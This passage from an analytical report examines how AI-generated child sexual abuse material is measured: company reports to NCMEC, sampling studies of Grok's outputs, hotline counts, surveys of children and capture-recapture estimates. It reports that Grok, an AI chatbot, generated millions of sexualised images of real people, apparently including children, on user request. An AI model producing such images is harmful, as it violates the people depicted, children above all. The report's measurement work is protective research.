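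General technology companies are even harder to rank. One edition of Google's transparency report lists 599,046 reports covering 2.8 million items, with no separate figure for AI. Google told Thorn about the 600 or so uploads to its AI products in 2024, a tiny part of the more than 1 million reports it filed that year. It also said it had reported hundreds of thousands of pieces of drawn and computer-generated CSAM from its platforms, a category that mixes AI images with cartoons and edited pictures. Since all companies together marked only about 11,000 files as AI-generated in three years, either most of this material was not AI-generated or Google did not mark it as such.

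Ranking companies by the quality of their reports gives yet another order. NCMEC named 12 companies that filed at least 100 reports in 2025 and left out adequate location information in more than half of them. The list includes Invoke, Amazon AI Services, xAI and Character Technologies, which ran the chatbot service Character.AI, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. This comparison is more useful to the police than the number of reports, but neither measures how often people misuse each product.

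### Tools that file no reports

All these figures come from companies that run AI models on their own servers, where they can see what users type and upload. Anyone can also download an open model and run it on a home computer, in which case the developer receives no prompts or pictures and has nothing to detect or report. Invoke, which also publishes a free version of its software that people run themselves, told Thorn it cannot collect figures on that version. All of its 3,302 reports concern the hosted service. The French company Mistral relies on users to report problems with its open models.

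People do misuse such models. Thorn keeps a list of models it has verified as adapted for making CSAM, and Invoke uses the list to block them. Blocking can't remove copies that people already have. NCMEC may still receive a picture made on a home computer if the user later uploads it to a service that scans files. The report would then come from a social network or storage company, quite possibly without any indication that AI was involved.

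"Nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, are a second gap. NCMEC says it is tracking cases across the United States in which people, often classmates of the victim, use these apps to create and spread harmful images. Operators that make money from such images have a reason not to report their customers, and those based outside the United States generally have no duty to. About 23 percent of the companies registered with the CyberTipline are foreign companies that signed up voluntarily, but nudify services are unlikely to do so.

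Some victims of these apps may have used NCMEC's Take It Down service, which helps people remove sexual images of themselves from before they turned 18. The service received more than 130,000 requests in 2025, but the published total does not separate AI-made images from real ones, so it can't be used to count these victims either.

The AI companies with the weakest safeguards therefore file the fewest reports. This affects trends as well as totals. If OpenAI and its competitors make their products harder to misuse, some users will give up and others will move to tools whose operators file no reports. Reports could then fall sharply while the number of abusive images stayed the same or grew. Reports could also rise because of an improvement, such as a nudify service starting to cooperate with NCMEC under new management.

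### What a usable disclosure would contain

OpenAI's policy paper proposes some sensible additions to individual reports. A provider would state whether the content is an image, a video or a chat, and whether AI generation is confirmed, suspected or unknown. If companies published half-yearly totals for these fields, outsiders could at least tell how many reports concern AI-generated material. But the fields would not show whether the product made the picture, how the company found it or how many people used the service. A disclosure that supports comparisons over time would need several more figures, some of which individual companies already publish:

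| Figure | What it would help to separate | Closest existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Active users, and how many can upload or generate images | Growth in use from growth in misuse per user | WIRED's comparison of ChatGPT's weekly users |
| Blocked requests and finished outputs, counted separately | Attempts from failures of the product | Civitai |
| Reports by detection method | New detection tools from new behaviour | Anthropic since 2026 |
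| Distinct accounts | Many offenders from a few persistent ones | Google, which acted against 360,375 accounts in the edition with 599,046 reports |
| Dates of changes in scanning, review or bundling | Breaks in the series from real changes | None among these companies |

The detection rate would be the most valuable addition. OpenAI told Thorn that it tests its detection tools on suitable datasets to check their recall, the share of relevant cases that a tool finds, so it has some idea of what it misses. If OpenAI reported everything it found, the 126,226 items of early 2026 would mean there were about 210,000 incidents at 60 percent recall, or about 630,000 at 20 percent. Test files may be easier to recognise than what users upload, so the true number could be higher.

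Companies have some reason to be cautious about publishing such details. Mistral declined to give Thorn any performance figures for its classifiers. An offender who knew that a company scanned only for known files might try new ones, which is a reason not to describe a detection system closely. But publishing the number of active users or blocked requests would give an offender almost no help, so this risk is a weak reason to withhold those numbers.

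## Grok in January 2026: an estimate from a sample of outputs

Outsiders can rarely see what an AI product generates, so they depend on the figures its owner chooses to publish. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was an exception for a few weeks. It has an account on X, the social network that xAI also owns, and it publicly posted the pictures that users requested there. Researchers could therefore sample the pictures and estimate how many were sexualised, without relying on anyone to report them.

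In late December 2025, many users began asking Grok to sexualise photographs of real people, mostly women but also children. The requests multiplied after Elon Musk shared an altered picture of himself on 31 December. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, 14 times as many as in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, and the British regulator Ofcom opened one on 12 January. X restricted the feature to paying users around 9 January. On 14 January it announced that Grok's account would no longer put real people in revealing clothing.

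### From 101 images to 23,338

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. It used an AI tool to help classify them, and a spokesperson told South West Londoner that the sample was also "manually reviewed" (*Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*). The counts and scaled totals below are CCDH's, as reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and the intervals are calculated from them.

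| | Images in sample | Share of sample | Scaled to all images | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised, adults and children | 12,995 | 65.0% | 3,002,712 | 2.97 to 3.03 million |
| Sexualised, apparently showing children | 101 | 0.505% | 23,338 | 18,800 to 27,900 |

CCDH estimated the totals by multiplying each share found in the sample by the number of images Grok had posted. Its figures imply that Grok had posted about 4,621,000 images, so each image in the sample represents 231 images on X, and 101 images in the sample give an estimate of about 23,300.

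The figure of 23,338 looks exact, but another random sample of the same size might easily have contained 90 images of children, or 115. The usual formula for a 95 percent confidence interval shows how much the result could vary by chance:

**p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)**

Here p is the share found in the sample (0.00505) and n is the sample size (20,000). The part after the ± sign is 0.00098, so the interval runs from 0.41 to 0.60 percent, or from 18,800 to 27,900 images. If researchers drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true share. Wilson's formula, which works better for rare outcomes, gives a slightly higher range of 19,200 to 28,300.

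CCDH also expressed its result as one sexualised image of a child every 41 seconds. With the interval included, that becomes one every 34 to 51 seconds. The estimate of 3 million sexualised images has a much smaller margin of sampling error, about 1 percent either way, because it is based on 13,000 images instead of 101.

### Two other samples

In the New York Times, Conger and colleagues made a separate estimate from 525,000 images that Grok posted between 1 and 7 January. One AI model identified images containing women, another classified those images as sexual or not, and people checked a selection of the results. Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* (2026), written for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, used one of Google's Gemini models to analyse 20,000 images.

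| | AI Forensics | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of the images | 25 December – 1 January | 1–7 January | 29 December – 8 January |
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| What counted | Anyone in minimal attire | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone |
| Share | 53% | At least 41% | 65% |
| Scaled total | None | 1.8 million of 4.4 million | 3.0 million of 4.6 million |
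| Images of children | 30 (0.15%) | No estimate | 101 (0.5%) |

The shares differ mainly because the three groups counted different things. Of the AI Forensics images that showed people in minimal attire, 81 percent showed women. Women in minimal attire therefore appeared in 43 percent of all its images, close to the newspaper's figure of at least 41 percent. This agreement is good evidence that the result for women does not depend on one organisation's software or judgement.

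The results for children agree much less closely. AI Forensics found less than a third of CCDH's share, and its interval would run from about 0.10 to 0.20 percent, well below CCDH's, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. AI Forensics looked mostly at earlier days, and its 30 images included only young women and girls in minimal attire, while CCDH counted sexualised images of any child. The two groups may also have judged age differently.

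### Judging age by appearance

A confidence interval doesn't account for mislabeled images in the sample, and age is especially hard to label here. Bouchaud found that the women in Grok's images had a median apparent age of 22.5, so many of them looked only a few years older than 18. Someone looking at an image usually can't find out the actual age of a real person in the original photograph, and an invented person has no actual age.

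As with Amazon's scans, even a small error rate matters here, because adults outnumber children in the sexualised images by more than a hundred to one. If CCDH mistook three in every thousand of those adults for children, 39 of the 101 images it counted as showing children would actually show adults, and the estimate would fall to about 14,300. If it made no such mistakes but recognised only 70 percent of the children, the true total would be about 33,300. Both numbers are outside the confidence interval, so errors in judging age could affect the estimate more than sampling error.

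AI Forensics' results show how much a software count can differ from one checked by hand. Gemini classified 2 percent of the images, or about 400, as showing someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. That group included 18-year-olds, who are legally adults, and people in ordinary clothes. Bouchaud checked the group by hand and found only 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire.

### "Sexualised" is much broader than CSAM

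According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH's definition included photorealistic images of a person in a sexual position or situation, or in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. This is a reasonable way to measure what Grok's users were doing to people's photographs, but American law defines CSAM by sexually explicit conduct, which a picture of a child in swimwear does not normally show. NCMEC makes a similar distinction when it asks companies to remove pictures of identified victims. It calls sexually suggestive images that may not meet the definition of CSAM "exploitative".

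As of January, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline that assesses child sexual abuse material, had seen clearly illegal images on the dark web that were allegedly made with Grok, but nothing comparable among Grok's images on X, according to Bloomberg's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk’s Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026). The attribution to Grok came from users of the dark web forum, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026).

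The 23,000 figure is therefore not an estimate of CSAM, and the number of images that met the legal definition could be far smaller. Even if none of the 101 sampled images met it, others on X might have. A random sample of 20,000 images with no cases is still compatible with a true share of up to about 3 in 20,000, which would be almost 700 images on X. Legal images can also seriously harm the children in them.

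CCDH did not look at users' requests, so its totals combine altered photographs of real people with pictures that Grok generated from text alone. The totals may also include images of people who were already wearing swimwear in the original photograph. The 3 million images can't be counted as 3 million victims either. The 20,000 images in AI Forensics' sample came from 8,500 users, and several users sometimes altered the same person's picture.

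### Was the sample random?

The formula also assumes that every image had the same chance of selection. A sample that favoured popular posts, for example, would give a biased share however large it was. CCDH describes its sample as random and representative. AI Forensics collected its sample without filtering for content, but called it "not exhaustive" and did not scale its results up to all of Grok's images. The newspaper's sample was 26 times as large as CCDH's, which makes chance errors negligible but does not reduce bias or correct wrong labels.

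Deletions can bias a sample too. By 15 January, only 29 of CCDH's 101 images of children were still accessible on X, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*. If CCDH had found only those 29, the same calculation would have produced an estimate of 6,700 instead of 23,338. Any images that X removed before CCDH collected its data would likewise make the published estimate too low.

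### The response from xAI and X

Neither company responded to the New York Times. X said publicly that it had "zero tolerance for any forms of child sexual exploitation", and on 14 January Musk said he was aware of "literally zero" naked underage images generated by Grok. CCDH's estimate doesn't disprove Musk's claim, since an image could count as sexualised without nudity, but it doesn't support the claim either. The claim also concerns a much narrower group of images than the ones that caused the outcry.

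Engadget advised some caution about CCDH's results because an AI tool had classified the images. It was more confident about the total number of images because it had heard that many outside analytics services get reliable data through X's official interface. CCDH is also a long-standing opponent of X. Musk sued it in 2023 over how it had collected data for a study of hate speech. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. That history is a reason to check CCDH's work. The two other samples broadly support its finding that sexualised images made up a very large share of Grok's output, but they support its figure on children much more weakly.

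### What xAI and X reported to NCMEC

xAI filed more than 135,000 reports in 2025 and more than 127,000 between 1 January and 22 April 2026, according to a letter to Senator Grassley from Fernández (2026), who runs the company's government affairs in the Americas. That is an increase from about 370 reports a day to 1,130. The letter does not mention the events of January or specify how many reports concerned them.

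Some of the increase may be old reports that xAI resubmitted. More than 90 percent of xAI's 2025 reports originally contained too little information about the user for police to act on. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, NCMEC raised the problem with xAI and eventually with X, and xAI then resubmitted all its past reports with more detail. Fernández wrote that by 10 January the company had resubmitted reports for 28,255 users. If NCMEC received many of these as new reports in January, they raised the 2026 count without any new incidents.

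xAI's poor reports may also explain part of the uncertainty in NCMEC's AI figures. If NCMEC counted all 135,000 as AI-linked, they made up about a third of the 400,000 such reports in 2025 that did not come from Amazon. As with OpenAI's reports, only about 52,000 of them could fit outside the two vaguest categories in NCMEC's breakdown, so at least 83,000 would have to be in those two.

xAI was still on NCMEC's list of companies whose 2025 reports mostly lacked location details, but NCMEC noted significant improvement in early 2026. By August, most of xAI's reports included a location, and they also included the text of image requests where relevant, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of a letter from NCMEC. Future reports should therefore make it easier to tell uploads from attempts to generate something new.

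X reports separately from xAI. According to *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*, X said in September 2025 that it had reported "hundreds of thousands" of images to NCMEC and that it detected most CSAM automatically by matching hashes of known files. This method can't find images that Grok has just made, so X's reports could have stayed level while Grok was posting hundreds of thousands of images a day.

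### Why neither number can be converted into the other

At its average rate for early 2026, xAI would have filed about 12,500 reports in 11 days. Dividing this by CCDH's 23,338 images would not give the share of them that xAI reported. The reports cover Grok's app and website as well as X, and may concern files that users uploaded or requests that Grok refused. CCDH counted only pictures that Grok had posted on X, most of which xAI may have had no duty to report. The 12,500 is also based on an average over nearly four months, and xAI has not published a count for the 11 days that CCDH studied.

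In the formula R = U × v × d × s × k + F, a sample of outputs gives an estimate of U × v, the number of actual incidents, for one service and one definition. One could calculate the detection rate d from this estimate and R only if both covered the same incidents and s, k and F were also known.

A more direct method would be for CCDH, X and xAI to check which of the 101 sampled images met the legal definition, and whether X or xAI had reported each of those to NCMEC. If 60 met it and the companies had reported 30 of them, the share reported would be 50 percent, with an interval of roughly 37 to 63 percent. This estimate would be imprecise, but more informative about what companies miss than any number of report totals.

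### Where sampling works

Sampling is especially useful for measuring change because researchers can repeat it with the same method. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that about half of the images in its sample from the turn of the year showed people in minimal attire, and that the share was below 10 percent by 13 and 14 January. This is fairly strong evidence that the new restrictions on X had an effect, though the people making images had also changed. Paying or otherwise verified users made 22 percent of the images before X restricted the feature and almost all of them afterwards.

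The same sample doesn't cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still generate sexual content in private. Some people who stopped using the public account may have moved to the app. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. But outsiders can generally read a conversation only if someone has shared it, so these 2,000 may be very different from the rest.

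Even public posts are hard to sample without the platform's cooperation. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch into sexualised images on the platform. xAI has access to Grok's private outputs, so it could draw a random sample of them, or let an independent auditor do so under strict privacy rules, and publish the share that showed children.

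The sample would have to be very large if such images were rare. To estimate a share of 0.5 percent to within a tenth of its value, a company would need about 76,000 images. For a share of one in 100,000, which is more realistic for CSAM on a service with working safeguards, it would need about 38 million. Most of the checking would have to be automatic, which would bring back the problem of false positives. Models that people run on their own computers leave no central record to sample, so measuring their effects requires other methods, such as surveys of victims.

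## Hotline searches and surveys of children

NCMEC may never learn about an image that someone makes on a home computer and posts on a site that files no reports. Hotline searches and surveys of children can pick up such images because they don't depend on company reports. Hotline analysts search the web and assess what they find, and researchers ask children whether anyone has made sexual pictures of them. Both methods still miss a great deal for other reasons.

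### The hotline's figures

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is one of the few hotlines in the world allowed to search for CSAM as well as act on public tips, according to its report *Harm without limits* (2026). Its staff decide whether each image or video is criminal under British law, which treats a realistic AI-generated image like a photograph. The IWF's hashes match only exact copies, so a picture with one altered pixel counts as a new image, according to its *Our Methodology and Data Standards*.

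The IWF counts reports, web pages, images and videos separately, because one page can hold thousands of images. This matters a lot for its AI figures, which moved in different directions in 2025. The table covers only realistic material:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with AI-generated CSAM | 42 | 193 | 491 | – |
| Still images | – | about 7,050 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
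| Videos | – | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| Images and videos together | – | 7,063 | 8,029 | – |

Whether AI-generated CSAM appears to have risen or fallen in 2025 depends on whether one counts images, videos or reports. Images and videos together rose by 14 percent, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026), and videos account for all of that rise. Still images fell by about 35 percent from the level in IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, which covers 2024. The number of reports containing such material rose by 154 percent, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%*.

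In October 2026 the IWF announced that it had found more AI-generated images in six months than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports 6,310 images for the six months and 4,512 for 2025. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives 4,586 for 2025, which would make the increase 38 percent instead of 40. The 74-image difference has no obvious explanation but is too small to matter.

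The base year matters much more, because 2025 was a low year for still images. The IWF found about 590 a month in 2024, 380 a month in 2025 and 1,050 a month in early 2026. The early 2026 rate is 2.8 times the 2025 rate but only 1.8 times the 2024 rate.

### How analysts recognise AI-generated images

Under the IWF's written rule, analysts record an item as AI-generated only if its source or metadata (information stored with the file) suggests it. Euronews' *Infinite violations* (2026) describes a broader rule, under which obvious mistakes in the picture or a statement by the victim can also count. Practice may well be broader than the written rule. The IWF's chief executive, Kerry Smith, writes that experts can often recognise some images as synthetic only because they know the child and that the event never happened.

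Under either rule, the IWF's analysts, like NCMEC's, can fail to recognise realistic images as AI-generated. Analysts used to cite a polished, airbrushed look as a sign of AI, but in 2025 they found that many AI-generated images looked like ordinary amateur photographs. An image that nobody recognises as AI-generated still counts towards the IWF's total for CSAM, but not towards its AI figure. The count of AI-generated still images may therefore have fallen in 2025 partly because analysts recognised a smaller share of them.

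The IWF also doesn't class an image as criminal unless staff are completely confident that it shows a child. In October 2025 it began to grade as "exploitative" some of the images it had excluded, including borderline ones and ones where the age was in doubt. It put more than 72,000 images in this category in just over two months. The strict rule on age keeps false positives low but leaves out some real CSAM, whereas Amazon accepted more false positives in its training data in order to miss less CSAM.

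### Staff hours and search areas

The IWF has 17 analysts, who search for material and respond to reports, and 14 assessors, who grade images and videos. In 2025 it assessed more than 600,000 files from a British police database, a significant proportion of which were not criminal. Staff grading police files can't grade files from the web at the same time, so the yearly count depends on how the IWF divides its work as well as on how much CSAM exists. If some of the AI-generated images came from the police database, the count also depends on what the police seized.

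A few large finds can change the total considerably. In 2024, each report with realistic AI material led to an average of 37 images and videos. The IWF says some creators generate large sets showing the same child, and a single collection of 1,000 images would have increased the 2025 image count by more than a fifth.

Analysts can't see material on private devices, in encrypted file-sharing networks or behind paywalls, according to Euronews. The IWF therefore calls what it sees only a partial view. Nobody knows what share of AI-generated CSAM is in places the IWF can search, and that share could change. If offenders moved from open forums to encrypted groups, the count would fall even if they produced more.

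### Evidence of real growth in videos

Despite these limits, the IWF's video figures measure finished material. IWF staff assessed each of the 3,443 videos and found it to be criminal, so the count excludes the refused requests, uploads of old photographs and unchecked hash matches included in the AI-linked reports. Many people wrongly took the 8,400 percent rise in those reports to be a rise in finished material.

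Better detection is also a poor explanation for the rise from 13 videos in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, because the IWF would have had to overlook more than 99 percent of the AI-generated videos it encountered in 2024. The early videos flickered and moved jerkily, and analysts found them easy to tell from real footage, so analysts were more likely to miss AI-generated videos in 2025 than in 2024. Higher productivity doesn't explain the rise either, because the team of 31 people would have had to become 265 times as productive in a year.

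Realistic AI-generated videos therefore very likely became much more common in the places the IWF searches. The factor of 265 is far less certain, because the starting count was only 13 and one overlooked collection could change the factor greatly. The rise in still images in 2026 is weaker evidence of growth, because it followed a fall that the IWF's figures do not explain.

AI-generated items made up 1 percent of the criminal images the IWF recorded in 2025 and about 5 percent of the 63,682 criminal videos counted by IWF (2026). These shares depend less on staff hours than totals do, because extra hours should turn up more of both AI-generated and other material. But they apply only to what the IWF found. If AI-generated videos are more common on open forums than in private chats, for example, 5 percent is too high for the internet as a whole.

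The IWF placed 65 percent of the AI-generated videos in the most serious legal category, compared with 43 percent of other criminal videos, and concludes that offenders are using AI to create more violent material. That is plausible, but the gap could also arise if analysts found the two kinds of video on different sites.

### Reports from the children themselves

Children in the UK can use Report Remove to ask the IWF to take down or block sexual images of themselves. Since 2025 they have been able to say if they think an image is fake. They did so in 397 reports in 2025 and 420 in the first half of 2026, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). The IWF found criminal imagery in 221 of the 2025 reports and 268 of the 2026 reports.

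Children made 1,894 submissions to Report Remove in 2025, and about one in five involved suspected fakes. These are requests for help, so the count does not depend on whether a platform detected anything. The share of fakes is far higher than the 1 percent of images in the IWF's general count, but the two are hard to compare because a child who is sure that an image is fake may have a particular reason to report it, and most images in the general count come from other sources.

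The press release says that analysts "confirmed" more AI or otherwise manipulated imagery in the half-year than in all of 2025. The analysts confirmed that the imagery was criminal, but the label "faked" comes from the child and also covers ordinary photo editing. The option to use that label was new in 2025, so more children may have used it in 2026 only because more of them knew about it.

### Asking a representative sample

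Unlike counts of reports and images, surveys have a known denominator, which is the number of children asked. The largest recent survey on sexual deepfakes is a joint project of UNICEF (the United Nations children's agency), the child-protection network ECPAT and the international police organisation INTERPOL, and covers 11 countries. In each country, interviewers surveyed about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 and 1,000 parents or carers in a nationally representative sample of households.

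In some of the 11 countries surveyed, 1 in 25 children said that someone had turned pictures of them into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year, according to UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026). UNICEF estimates a total of at least 1.2 million children across all 11 countries.

UNICEF writes that these 1.2 million children "disclosed" the abuse, but only about 11,000 children took part. The researchers took the share of children in each country who said yes and multiplied it by the number of children who use the internet there, based on UN population figures and estimates of internet use. Suppose a country has 5 million children aged 12 to 17, of whom 90 percent are online, and 4 percent of those interviewed say yes:

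**5,000,000 × 0.90 × 0.04 = 180,000 children**

Only about 40 children in the sample would have said yes, so the estimate is sensitive to chance. The formula used for Grok's images gives a 95 percent interval of 2.8 to 5.2 percent, or about 125,000 to 235,000 children. The actual margin of error is probably wider, because household surveys usually interview several families in the same neighbourhood, and neighbours tend to resemble one another.

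In a US survey that Thorn published in 2025, about 6 percent of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them. Thorn's participants were older on average than UNICEF's, and its figure isn't limited to the past year, so it doesn't show that American teenagers are at greater risk than those in the countries UNICEF surveyed.

Neither result is evidence of a rise, because a single survey measures only the level at one time. UNICEF nevertheless presents its estimate as confirming a fast-growing threat, and the IWF cites it as a sign that the upward trend in its own data "is mirrored internationally". Showing growth would require asking a similar sample the same question again. Answers from 2024 and 2026 would be much better evidence than a comparison of two different surveys.

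In some of the countries UNICEF surveyed, up to two-thirds of children said they worried that someone could use AI to make fake sexual images or videos. That is at least 16 times the highest share who said it had happened to them. Such widespread worry matters for children's lives, but it is weak evidence of how often the abuse occurs.

### What children can and can't report

Surveys undercount victims because some never learn of the images and others don't want to tell an interviewer about them, especially if a parent is in the next room. Staff at Childline, the British helpline that runs Report Remove with the IWF, say that children who contact them about such images are often frightened and ashamed.

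Other errors make survey estimates too high. A child may remember something from 15 months ago as having happened within the past year. Someone may falsely claim to have made a fake nude, or a child may count an edited picture that was insulting but not sexually explicit. Children also can't easily tell whether someone used AI or ordinary editing software, so their answers to a question about AI may cover both.

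Errors in both directions can cancel out, making a survey's figure look more reliable than it is. Suppose 20 of 1,000 children are victims, but only 10 of them know it and say yes. If 1 percent of the other 980 say yes by mistake, that adds about 10 more. The survey then gives the correct rate of 2 percent, although half of the children who said yes are not victims and half of the victims said no. As in Amazon's scans, a small error rate matters because true cases are rare.

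Surveys of teenagers also miss much of the material the IWF sees. UNICEF interviewed children aged 12 to 17, but 44 percent of the AI-generated images the IWF assessed in 2025 appeared to show children aged 7 to 10. Some of those images show real children who were too young for the survey, and others show children who don't exist and so can't be interviewed. Even a perfect survey would therefore measure the share of children affected rather than the amount of AI-generated CSAM.

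### Childlight's estimates of wider online abuse

Childlight pools many representative surveys to estimate how common online sexual abuse of children is. In its June 2026 update, Stevenson and colleagues estimate that 26.6 percent of children experience online solicitation at some point in childhood, and that 6.7 percent experienced it in the past year. They estimate that 7.3 percent had unwanted exposure to sexual content in the past year.

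The solicitation in these estimates covers a much wider range of experiences than deepfakes do. It can be anything from a casual sexual question to a long conversation that leads to an exchange of sexual pictures. The person asking may be an adult or a classmate, and most of the surveys didn't record which. Some surveys asked only about messages aimed at the child personally, while others also counted messages that may have gone to many people.

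Stevenson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether all of this is sexual abuse. They use the broad definition because several international bodies do, and because such messages can be harmful and may lead to worse. Those are good reasons to measure the messages, but the index's foreword goes further, saying that two children in a class of 30 will experience "sexual exploitation or abuse online" by the end of the year. Two in 30 is the 6.7 percent figure for solicitation, so the claim holds only under the broad definition. The foreword doesn't mention that a classmate's question could count.

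The recall period also makes a large difference. If 6.7 percent of children were solicited each year, and the risk were independent from one year to the next, 29 percent would have experienced it at least once after five years:

**1 − (1 − 0.067)⁵ = 0.29**

The childhood figure of 26.6 percent is thus roughly what four or five years of such risk would produce. Some children probably face it year after year, though, which would make the number who ever experience it smaller. The childhood figure also draws partly on adults' memories of growing up with different technology, so it isn't a forecast for children growing up now.

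Regional comparisons are also difficult. Stevenson and colleagues warn that higher rates may reflect more internet access or greater willingness to disclose, as well as more abuse. Representative surveys are scarce in South Asia, West and Central Africa, and the Middle East and North Africa, although hotline data show high volumes and rates of CSAM in two of these regions. The review includes only studies published by the end of 2024, so its pooled figures contain very little evidence about the AI tools behind the 2025 reports.

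### The survey estimate beside the report count

UNICEF's estimate is several times as large as the worldwide number of AI-linked reports that did not come from Amazon, and thousands of times as large as the number of identified victims:

| Source | Number | What it counts | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNICEF | 1.2 million | Children aged 12 to 17 | 11 countries, one year |
| NCMEC, without Amazon | 400,000 | AI-linked reports | Worldwide, 2025 |
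| IWF | 8,029 | AI-generated images and videos | Searches, tips and other sources, 2025 |
| NCMEC | 7,000 | Reports of users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | Worldwide, 2025 |
| IWF's Report Remove | 397 | Children's reports of suspected fakes | UK, 2025 |
| NCMEC | 275 | Identified direct victims | Worldwide, 2024 and 2025 |

In this table, UNICEF's figure of 1.2 million counts victims, while the figure of 7,000 counts reports of finished material. The lower number of reports therefore doesn't show that UNICEF is wrong, and dividing 7,000 by 1.2 million doesn't show that companies detect only 0.6 percent of the abuse.

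Surveys estimate how many children are affected, while NCMEC counts reports from companies, so the two figures could differ by a factor of hundreds and move in opposite directions even if both were perfectly accurate. For example, a boy might use a nudify app on a classmate's photograph and show the result to friends on his phone. If the girl finds out and tells an interviewer, she adds one child to the survey estimate, even though companies might never report the image. A man who uploads 200 synthetic images to a service that reports each one adds 200 to NCMEC's count and nothing to the survey estimate.

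The survey shows that a low number of reports is weak evidence that few children are affected. But it doesn't establish whether the 85-fold growth in AI-linked reports reflects growth in abuse, because it provides no earlier figure and doesn't cover the same events as the reports.

### Estimating what nobody found

A different method uses the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how much both of them missed. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish in a lake, release them, and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. The formula is:

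**N = n₁ × n₂ / m**

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of items on the two lists, m is the number on both, and N is the estimated total.

Suppose two hotlines search the same websites in the same week without consulting each other. One finds 600 different abuse images, the other finds 400, and 60 images are on both lists. The second hotline therefore found 10 percent of the first one's images. If it also found 10 percent of all the images on these sites, its 400 images are 10 percent of a total of 4,000 (600 × 400 / 60). Together the hotlines found 940 different images, so they would have missed about 3,060. Because the overlap is small, the 95 percent interval for the total is wide, roughly 3,100 to 4,800 images.

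The method is useful because it estimates the detection rate, which cannot be calculated from the count of reports. In the example, the first hotline found 15 percent of the images and the second found 10 percent.

But it relies on strong assumptions. The set of images must stay the same during both searches, every image must have a similar chance of discovery, and finding an image on one list must not make it more likely to be on the other. The hotlines must also recognise when they have found the same image. The next table shows what happens if the true total is always 4,000 but one of these assumptions fails:

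| What happens | Images on both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 60 | 4,000 |
| The hotlines send each other tips | 120 | 2,000 |
| They search mostly different sites | 20 | 12,000 |
| A third of the shared images don't match because someone altered them | 40 | 6,000 |

Real hotlines violate several of these assumptions. They pass leads to one another, which helps remove images but undermines this calculation. INHOPE, an international association, combines data from 57 hotlines in 50 countries, and its totals include the IWF's (Stevenson, Krzeczkowska and colleagues, 2026, *2026 Into the Light Index on Technology-Facilitated Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse*). If the IWF's list were compared with INHOPE's, the IWF's entries would therefore be on both. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection runs a crawler that looks for known images by their hashes. If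 two crawlers work from similar hash lists, both will find the same known images and miss the same new ones, and the estimate will be much too low.

AI-generated images are especially difficult to count in this way. People can create new ones between the two searches, and a slightly altered version may count as a copy or a new image, depending on the definition. The estimated total excludes images that neither hotline could find, such as those on a private computer.

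There seems to be no published estimate of the amount of AI-generated CSAM based on overlapping lists, but researchers have used the method to study other hidden crimes. Bernard Silverman, the statistician who audited Childlight's index, used several lists to estimate that the UK had 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims of modern slavery in 2013. With three or more lists, the method can allow for some dependence between them, which it can't do with two.

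Two hotlines could try the method on a small scale by separately searching the same fixed set of public websites in the same week. They couldn't share tips with each other until both had finished, and a delay of more than a few days would be hard to justify because the tips concern abused children. They could then use perceptual hashes to match what they found and publish n₁, n₂ and m. The result would cover only those websites, but it would include an estimate of how much material trained analysts miss there.
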